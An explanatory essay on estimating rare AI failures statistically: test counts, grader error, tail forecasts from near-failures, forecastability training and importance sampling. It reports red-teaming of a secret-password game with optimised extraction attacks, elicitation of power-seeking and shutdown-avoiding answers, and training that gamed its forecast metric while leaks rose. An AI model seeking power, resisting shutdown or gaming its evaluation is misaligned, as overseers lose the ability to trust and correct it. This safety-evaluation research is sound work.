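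## How many ordinary tests would it take to see a rare failure?

An ordinary test is one drawn from the deployment distribution, such as a real conversation that a developer replays with a new model. Let *p* be the probability that such a test produces a failure. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

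$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For the failure that Williams and colleagues imagine, which occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million tests have only a 9.5% chance of containing a case. To get a 95% chance, set *P* to 0.95 and solve for *n*:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} = 30 \text{ million}$$

If *n* tests produce no failures, the same algebra gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher, *n* tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

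| Independent tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure | Upper bound if no test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 30 million | 95% | 1 in 10 million |

After a million clean tests, the failure could still be thirty times as common as in the example. Even after 30 million clean tests, a billion conversations could contain a hundred failures.

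These figures assume that someone will notice a single failure. Williams and colleagues searched roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies for new misbehaviour. For that many replies, the rule of three would exclude anything more common than about 1 in 230,000. Their threshold was 1 in 35,000 because they required a misbehaviour to appear ten times instead of once and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

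### When a million tests are worth fewer

Tests in a suite often resemble one another, so they are not independent. A developer might write 10,000 scenarios and have a language model produce 100 variants of each. If the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together, the million tests are worth 10,000, and a clean result excludes only rates above 1 in 3,300. The resemblance is usually partial. For groups of *m* tests whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

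$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the million tests measure the failure rate about as precisely as 92,000 independent tests would. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 20,000. The chance of catching at least one failure also falls, though not by exactly the same factor.

Running one prompt 100 times can reveal a failure that the prompt produces once in a hundred replies, but it covers no new situations.

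A clean result also applies only to the mix of uses the tests were drawn from. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, and that its users are becoming more diverse. Suppose 30 million clean tests rule out failure rates above 1 in 10 million, and a new kind of task then grows to 1% of use. If the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of those tasks, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in a million, ten times the upper bound from the tests. Running more tests from the old mix would not have revealed these failures, because that mix did not include the new task.

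### A thousand false alarms

Someone also has to recognise the failure. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, a million tests will yield about 1,000 false alarms. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10 million, the same tests will yield an average of 0.1 real failures.

The developer can therefore learn almost nothing about the number of failures from the number of flags. Chance moves the count of false alarms by about 30 either way, so real failures could become a hundred times as common without visibly changing the total. Subtracting the expected false alarms would work only if the developer knew the grader's error rate to within about one part in 10 million. A grader that is stricter about what it flags raises fewer false alarms but misses more real failures. OpenAI describes this tradeoff in its work on users in distress, where it accepts some false alarms to catch a useful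 share of the real cases.

A second review can remove most of the false alarms. At five minutes each, a person could check 1,000 flagged replies in about 83 hours. But 30 million tests would produce 30,000 flags, which would take 2,500 hours to read and contain about three real failures, so a developer would probably have a stronger model discard most of the flags first. Human reviewers fall behind even sooner on live traffic. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages.

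But reviewing the flags cannot recover a failure that the first grader passed. If that grader catches a share *s* of failures, the upper bound after a clean result rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*). Catching 80% is good enough, since it raises the number of tests required only from 30 million to about 37 million. But for a kind of failure that the grader's instructions don't describe, *s* may be close to zero, and then no feasible number of tests is enough.

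The share of failures the grader catches, *s*, is also hard to measure. A reviewer who reads 10,000 unflagged replies has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies. Developers can plant known failures and count how many the grader finds, but this measures *s* only for the kinds of failure they thought to plant.

Adding a second grader to read everything helps less than it seems to, because two graders tend to miss the same cases. Ordinary software has shown a similar pattern. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Part of the reason, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based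 Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too. Likewise, if one model grader misses a subtly worded delusion, another probably will too.

### Small shares of 800 million people

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them were also among the 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new percentages for either group. If the percentages had stayed the same, the groups would have grown to about 630,000 and 1.35 million.

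Estimates this small are very sensitive to the detector's mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would have produced the same figure even if no user had shown any sign of psychosis. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that its estimates may change materially.

The assistant's failures are rarer than these signs of distress. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm failures and 5.2 mental-health failures per 100,000 replies. A random sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 26 self-harm failures and 36 mental-health failures, enough to notice if either rate doubled. Ordinary sampling works for failures like these, but a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies is 370 times rarer than the self-harm failures.

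Such rates are easy to confuse with scores on hard tests. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. That number apparently comes from GPT-5's score of 91% on suicide and self-harm conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, not from ordinary use.

### A million years of testing

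Engineers faced this problem long before language models. The requirement most often quoted for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to see a rare software failure in testing. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take more than a million years on average to appear if one copy were tested, or 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

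Fixing each failure and testing again does not solve the problem, because the common faults surface first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the software can give confidence that it has not.

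Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, made the same kind of calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, but in service rather than in tests before release.

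Chat assistants are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can generate thousands of replies at once. Butler and Finelli allow for such cases. By their formula, 16 days of testing could show that a system meets the aircraft standard if it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. Generating thirty million replies, about 23 times the number of conversations in the study by Williams and colleagues, would be expensive but possible. Grading them is harder, and Butler and Finelli noted that judging an output often takes longer than producing it. Agents are closer to the aircraft case, because thirty million one-hour tasks add up to about 3,400 years of running time.

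### Evidence other than tests

The usual reply is that nobody has to rely on tests alone. An engineer also knows how a system was built and how similar ones have behaved. Littlewood and Strigini represent this knowledge as a prior belief about the failure rate, which the test results then update. If the engineer starts from a special kind of complete ignorance, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has this chance of running for another *t*:

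$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is 50%. An engineer who wants a 50% chance of a million more failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before testing begins.

A good track record adds less to this belief than one might expect. If a way of building software has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and the engineer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is weak support for a claim that failures are one-in-a-billion events.

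Later statisticians developed conservative Bayesian bounds, which require only a partial prior belief and assume the worst about the rest. Say an assessor is 90% confident that a model's failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million, and needs to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 10 million. The least favourable assumption puts the remaining 10% of belief just above 1 in 10 million, where an unacceptable rate is hardest to detect. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence is at least

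$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-n/10^8}}{0.9\,e^{-n/10^8} + 0.1\,e^{-n/10^7}}$$

This reaches 95% confidence after about 8.3 million tests, far fewer than 30 million. But an assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs about 33 million. The reduction comes entirely from the initial confidence, which someone has to justify.

Engineers often set out the justification in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends building critical systems from few interacting parts whose failures are simple to model, which makes this argument easier to construct. A large neural network does not divide into parts like that.

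*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that a later international standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies the argument to AI and also calls for safety cases. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, because the possible inputs are effectively unlimited. Finite tests indeed can't give complete assurance, but the rule of three holds however many inputs are possible, provided the tests come from the same mix as real use. The unlimited range matters mainly because the mix keeps changing. Navaie also reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. Because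 the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share of papers that cite such a check extends up to 28%, close to the 30% the rule of three gives.

Mechanical engineers can also get evidence by loading a beam more heavily than anyone will in use. If it holds, they have good reason to trust it under ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini thought that software usually has no equivalent stress for testers to increase, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. To get similar evidence about a language model, a tester would need some measure of how close the model came to failing on the tests it passed.

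## Can the worst failures be forecast from the near-failures?

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model gives a dangerous answer to it, which measures how close the model is to failing on that prompt. If the probability is 1%, a single test will probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues use these near-failures to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a deployment hundreds of times larger than the test.

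### A line through the ten highest scores

Their forecast, the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps:

1. Draw prompts from the deployment distribution, say 1,000 of them, and estimate each one's elicitation probability *p*.
2. Convert each probability to a risk score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. Treat the highest as a score that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, the next as a score that two in 1,000 reach, and so on. These shares estimate *S*(ψ), the proportion of all prompts that score above ψ.
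4. Fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to the score *Q*(*n*) that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

Setting *S* to 1/*n* in the equation of the line gives

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

(The published formula has −*b* where this one has +*b*, which is a slip.)

Suppose the fit gives *a* = −3 and *b* = −11.41. For the 1-in-1,000 prompt, log *n* is 6.91, so *Q* is −(6.91 − 11.41)/(−3) = −1.50 and *p* is about 1.1%. The same line gives the rest of the table.

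| Prompt | Risk score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.50 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.73 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 38% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.80 | 64% |

A developer who took one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would have about a 94% chance of seeing no failures. If the line holds, 100,000 prompts with one reply each would produce about seven failures.

The double logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities. One in a million and one in a trillion are both practically zero, but their scores are −2.6 and −3.3. A score can also be any number, so every point on the line converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, however far a developer extends it.

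Fitting a straight line assumes that ψ has an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 of the generalised Pareto distribution. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by analogy with the scaling laws of language models, under which a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used in training. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is a crude kind of search, so they expected its results to improve with the number of draws in a similar way. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but the fit has to be tested on data.

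With only ten scores, the estimated slope is also typically off by about a third, even if the tail is perfectly straight. In the example, tilting the line by that much around the middle of the ten points changes the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt from 38% to 15% or 61%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For most of the experiments, *p* was the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A computer can calculate this probability exactly without generating any replies. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from a small set of prompts and compared those forecasts with the result for the worst prompt in a large set.

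Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the worst-prompt tests, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit, which in effect draws a bell curve through all the scores. That curve depends mainly on ordinary prompts, much as the gamma distribution at Fort Collins depended mainly on ordinary rain.

Over the full range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by far more than a factor of 100 on average. Many of these errors would not matter in practice, because a model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of any one sentence is usually tiny.

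A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer needs. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of the dangerous information. They then looked at cases where no test prompt drew out that information more than half the time but some prompt in the larger set did. A developer relying on the forecast would have missed 25% of those cases.

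Sampling like this takes a lot of compute, because a prompt that elicits a failure 0.1% of the time will produce none in 100 replies about nine times out of ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a less compute-intensive way of estimating each prompt's risk with the same kind of extrapolation. It forecasts from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to the other 70%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that direct estimates of rare-event probabilities could feed into the forecast.

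A developer can also forecast how common dangerous prompts are. In the worked example, about one prompt in 270,000 has an elicitation probability above 50%. Forecasts of such frequencies were off by a factor of about six on average, compared with several thousand for the log-normal fit. The frequency changes exponentially with the score, so a modest error in the score causes a large error in the frequency.

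The method also worked on prompts that nobody had written as attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In one question, the model chose between creating a government agency's policies and analysing the existing ones. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

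The advantage was smaller on the questions where a forecast matters most, those for which no tested system prompt had pushed the probability above 50%. The average errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. The two methods did about equally well on scores combined over groups of ten questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection to questionnaires also applies, since choosing option A is weak evidence of what an agent would do at work.

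None of these experiments went beyond about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require scoring a billion prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, about twice the range they tested, so the tail has more opportunity to depart from the line.

### A kind of prompt that the test lacks

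Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the forecast's errors come from. Leaving aside a remainder that is small for many tails, they show that

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual worst score} \approx T + C - G$$

The forecast is noisy even if the tail is exactly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, although by luck it might be a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 score. With ten scores, this noise makes the forecast too high on average. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the worst score to expect in a deployment 460 times the size of the test. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

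An earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls this bias "the safety-favorable direction". Schwarzer and Niekum now warn against using the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, the size of the deployment and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can add one of known size to an accurate forecast.

*C* comes from the curvature of the tail. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because the worst scores then rise above the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

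*G* is never negative, and it is positive when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in a language that the model's safety training barely covered, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 95% of these prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of them. The ten highest scores then all come from other languages, and the developer forecasts a worst elicitation probability of 38%, as in the example. A deployment of 100,000 prompts will include about ten in the barely covered language. The true worst probability is at least 95%, and the expected number of failures rises from about 7 to 16.

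A better curve would not correct this error. Schwarzer and Niekum consider using more than ten scores, placing them at different ranks and fitting a generalised Pareto tail. None of these changes removes *G*, because the test scores contain no information about the missing kind of prompt. A larger test helps only if it includes some of those prompts.

The method also sometimes underestimated the worst case in real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and scored each one by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and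 the forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

This is a harsh test, because it uses very few prompts and reports each model's worst result. An offensive first word is also very different from a dangerous answer. In a related measurement on the smallest Qwen model, the average forecast for a deployment ten times the size of the test was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. The result for the eleven models therefore shows that the method can underestimate on real prompts, which is the dangerous kind of error, but not that it always does. A developer who has only the test scores cannot tell whether the forecast is too high or too low.

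### Hotter than the statistical limit

Climate scientists faced a similar problem in June 2021, when a heat wave struck the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) counts several hundred to more than a thousand excess deaths. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and van Oldenborgh, 2022) reports that several cities broke their temperature records by several degrees Celsius.

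Researchers usually estimate how rare such heat is by fitting a generalised extreme value distribution, the counterpart of the generalised Pareto for yearly maxima, to each summer's highest temperature. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) reviews two studies that did this with station data from before 2021. In both, the fitted distribution had an upper limit below the hottest temperatures of 2021, which, taken literally, meant that those temperatures could not occur.

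For example, with a made-up threshold of 34°C, scale σ of 1.8°C and shape ξ of −0.3, the fitted tail ends at 34 + 1.8/0.3 = 40°C. The fit gives zero probability to anything hotter, including the 44.6°C measured in Kelowna. Even the million-year return level would be below 40°C, so using a longer return period would not have given any warning.

Both studies had allowed for a changing climate in their fits, so ignoring the warming trend was not the mistake. To estimate the role of climate change, Philip and colleagues included the 2021 temperatures in the fit and used long climate simulations. They concluded that human influence had made the heat wave about 2°C hotter and that it would have been "virtually impossible" without climate change. In the other study, Bercos-Hickey and colleagues estimated the human contribution at about 1°C.

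A fit that includes the event must have an upper limit above it. Including the event can be reasonable for explaining a heat wave afterwards, but it would not have helped an engineer choosing a design temperature in 2020. The estimated limit depends heavily on whether the record contains one exceptional summer. *Explaining the unexplainable* instead uses the dependence between extremes at different places, which provides more evidence than one station's record.

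A record of past events can contain every ingredient of a disaster without containing the combination that causes it. According to *Extremes on Rewind*, the 2021 heat wave had similar ingredients to earlier ones, but several were exceptionally strong at once. Pressure and temperature in the middle atmosphere broke records, and air flowed towards the coast from inland more strongly than in comparable events, keeping out the cool sea air. The heat wave also came under clear skies and close to the solstice, when sunshine is near its yearly maximum.

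The Gumbel-tail method never assigns a failure zero probability, because an exponential tail has no upper limit, but it can still assign a negligible one. In one especially bad split of an artificial test, Schwarzer and Niekum's forecast of the highest failure probability was ten orders of magnitude too low.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Engineers cannot change the atmosphere to suit their forecasts, but developers can change a model. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast works. Their method, forecastability training, repeats these steps:

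1. Take a large set of inputs and split it at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.
3. Compare the line with the highest scores in the simulated deployment.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour.

The first experiment was a password game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given a secret word and told never to reveal it. Each prompt was an attempt to extract the word. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the experiment reproduced the problem of a test set that misses a whole kind of input.

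On passwords that the training had not used, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. Forecasts of the highest leak probability had typically been off by a factor of nearly 60, and after training they were off by a factor of less than 2. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast afterwards with a formula. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

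In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps and the rest had none. Forecastability training reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, but ordinary training for a higher score reduced it 15-fold. Forecastability training did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum corrected both sets of forecasts with a formula, which brought its reduction to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training. The evidence that forecastability training beats simply making the system safer therefore comes mostly from the password game.

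This training can work because the large simulated deployments contain the rare kind of input. The model learns to respond to strong attacks in a way that can be predicted from its responses to weaker ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and layouts, but only with kinds of attack and trap included in the training. A developer who has never collected prompts in the neglected language cannot train the model to behave predictably on them.

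### When the forecast becomes the target

Training a model on the measure used to judge it can raise its score without making it better. This is an especially clear danger here because a model that fails everywhere is easy to forecast. In one version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum trained without any safeguard on the risk scores. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

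The main safeguard is an "improving-only mask", which makes training ignore any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk score. If the forecast is too low, training can lower the dangerous scores towards the forecast line but cannot raise the test scores to lift the line. The mask was not enough by itself. An early version that used it with the same split of prompts throughout made the model much safer but more than doubled the squared error. The forecasts improved in later runs, which drew a new split at every step and trained for longer.

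The first training runs on real toxic prompts failed more embarrassingly. They reduced the squared error by average factors of 5 to 326 at four model sizes, but when Schwarzer and Niekum gave three of the trained models 16 ordinary prompts, every reply was useless, and most were just strings of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour applied only to the first token (a word or part of a word) that the model generated. That token began the model's private reasoning, so the penalty did not measure changes in the reply. Training the models directly to avoid offensive words had caused the same collapse. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

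They then developed a gentler version for developers who want to change the model as little as possible, for example to keep earlier safety tests valid. It lets a score that has fallen rise back towards its original value, penalises any rise above that value, and limits how much the training can compress the tail. On the toxic prompts, this version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This gain is much smaller than the 60-fold one, but it comes from real prompts and working models.

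These limits apply only to the prompts used in training. In every one of the 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts, at least one prompt became riskier, by a factor of about ten in the worst case, even though the highest probabilities generally fell.

A model might also learn to fail in ways the score does not measure. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password a sentence later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum generated 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The trained version never leaked it. By the rule of three, zero leaks in 8,064 replies, even if the replies were independent, would rule out only leak rates above about 1 in 2,700 on those prompts. The trained models' forecasts also improved under five other tail-fitting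 methods not used in training, but all five relied on the same first-token score.

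## Can rare failures be sampled on purpose and still be given a probability?

Red-teaming produces actual examples of failures that a forecast from near-failures can only predict. Experts or automated tools attack a model until it misbehaves, which shows the developer how it can go wrong. But the attackers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, so their success rate, like the score on any deliberately difficult test suite, doesn't show how often those failures will occur in use.

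Two methods let a tester look for failures on purpose and still estimate their frequency. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur, by a known factor, and then corrects the estimate for that factor. Subset simulation moves towards the failure in steps and records how rare each step is. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling, as long as the tester can calculate the correction.

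### Correcting for a biased sample

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of meeting case *x* in deployment, and *q*(*x*) the probability of drawing it in the test. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in deployment is

$$P = \sum_x p(x)f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The second sum is an average over cases drawn from *q*, so a tester who draws *n* such cases can estimate it as

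$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)f(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The ratio *w* is the weight of a case. A failure on a case sampled 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure. Over many repeats, the estimates average out to the true rate, as long as *q* gives some probability to every case on which the model can fail.

For example, suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a user in acute crisis, and the assistant fails in 10% of those. A sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations would usually contain no crisis at all. The tester instead makes half of the 1,000 tests crises:

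- each crisis conversation has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002
- each other conversation has a weight of 0.9999/0.5 ≈ 2

If 50 of the 500 crisis conversations fail and none of the others do, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about five million tests to produce 50 failures.

### How a few huge weights ruin the estimate

Suppose the assistant also fails in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations, in a way the tester does not suspect. The true failure rate is then about 11 in 100,000. There is a 95% chance that the 500 ordinary tests contain no such failure and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000, eleven times too low. Otherwise, a single failure with a weight of 2 makes the estimate about 18 times too high. The estimates would still be correct on average over many repeats, but the developer has only one estimate. In the 95% case, the sample gives no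 warning of the error, because all its failures have the same small weight.

Weights can easily become huge when a tester samples replies from an altered model that fails more often than the original. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is a product of per-token ratios. If the altered model gives each token of a 100-token reply 10% less probability than the original does, the reply's weight is (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000.

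Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{P}) = \frac{P^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here *r* is the share of the altered model's replies that fail. χ² measures how unevenly the alteration changes the probabilities of different ways of failing, and it is zero if they all become more likely by the same factor. With *r* at 50% and χ² at zero, 100 replies give a standard error of 10%, however rare the failure is in the original model. If χ² is 100, the standard error is 142%.

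A tester can't reliably measure χ² from the sample, because the failures with the largest weights are the ones the altered model under-produces and are therefore the most likely to be missing from it. Yang and colleagues write that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

### Approaching the failure in steps

Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001 for engineering reliability problems, needs a risk score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. The tester sets a series of thresholds on this score. If *F*₁ is the set of cases above the lowest threshold, *F*₂ the smaller set above the next, and *F*ₘ the set of actual failures, then

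$$P(F_m) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \cdots \times P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Each factor can be as large as one in ten, so a small sample is enough to estimate it. With 200 cases at a time, the procedure is:

1. Draw 200 cases at random from the chosen distribution and score them.
2. Keep the 20 highest. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold, which about a tenth of all cases exceed.
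3. Make small random changes to the 20 cases, using an acceptance rule that keeps likely cases more common than unlikely ones. If a change would take a case below the threshold, leave the case as it was and count it again. Continue until there are 200 cases above the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 with higher thresholds until enough of the 200 cases are failures.

Suppose a tester completes four levels at 0.1 each, and 30 of the 200 cases at the last level fail. The estimate is

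$$0.1^4 \times \frac{30}{200} = 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

This takes 920 tests, with 200 at the start and 180 new ones for each of the four levels. Direct sampling would need about 2 million tests to yield 30 failures.

That comparison overstates the advantage of subset simulation, because every level adds some error. Even if the 200 cases at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 46%, against 18% for 30 failures found directly. Direct sampling would reach 46% with about 320,000 tests, so the saving is closer to 350-fold than 2,000-fold. The cases are also not independent, since each level is generated from only 20 of the cases before it. The saving is still large, and *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) finds, across 100 repeated runs on a problem with a known answer, that the method drastically outperforms direct sampling for rare events.

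### Cut-ins and heat waves

Engineers who test driverless cars use importance sampling in simulators. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close once every 10,000 miles on real roads. A simulator can stage such a cut-in every 10 miles and count each resulting crash as 1/1,000 of a crash. A million simulated miles then contain as many close cut-ins as a billion real ones. The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends on the simulator and on the estimate of how often real drivers cut in this closely.

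Climate scientists use a related method that runs many simulations side by side. At set times they copy the runs that seem headed for an extreme, end some of the others, and adjust the runs' statistical weights to compensate. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used this method to study week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest in a simplified climate model. They started 400 runs on 2 July and aimed for extreme heat in early August. To choose which runs to copy, they used a fast AI weather model to forecast how hot each one would become.

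With 400 runs, this method accurately estimated return levels for return periods of up to 50,000 years, the longest that Lancelin and colleagues could check against 50,000 ordinary runs. Direct sampling with 400 runs was accurate only up to about 50 years. For a 10,000-year heat wave, the method was over 100 times as efficient by most of their measures, but only 10 to 25 times as efficient by one measure for France.

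The usual version of the method did much worse. It copies the runs that are hottest now, but current temperature is a poor predictor of a heat wave three weeks away. Its return levels stopped rising at return periods of about 100 years, "falsely suggesting an upper limit on heat wave intensity". A developer who used a poor risk score to guide a search for AI failures could get similar false reassurance.

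The AI weather model was also a poor substitute for the climate model, and by itself it misjudged even heat waves expected about once a decade. It could still rank the runs well enough to guide the search, because the climate model produced the heat waves and the weights corrected for the copying. Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well the climate model's rare heat waves match real ones.

### From single tokens to harmful replies

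Wu and Hilton began with a much simpler rare event than dangerous advice: one particular token becoming a language model's top prediction. They tested three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random token strings, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

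Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity without finding any failures, and then by direct sampling. However, many of the raw estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities before scoring them, and a developer studying a new failure would have no such curve.

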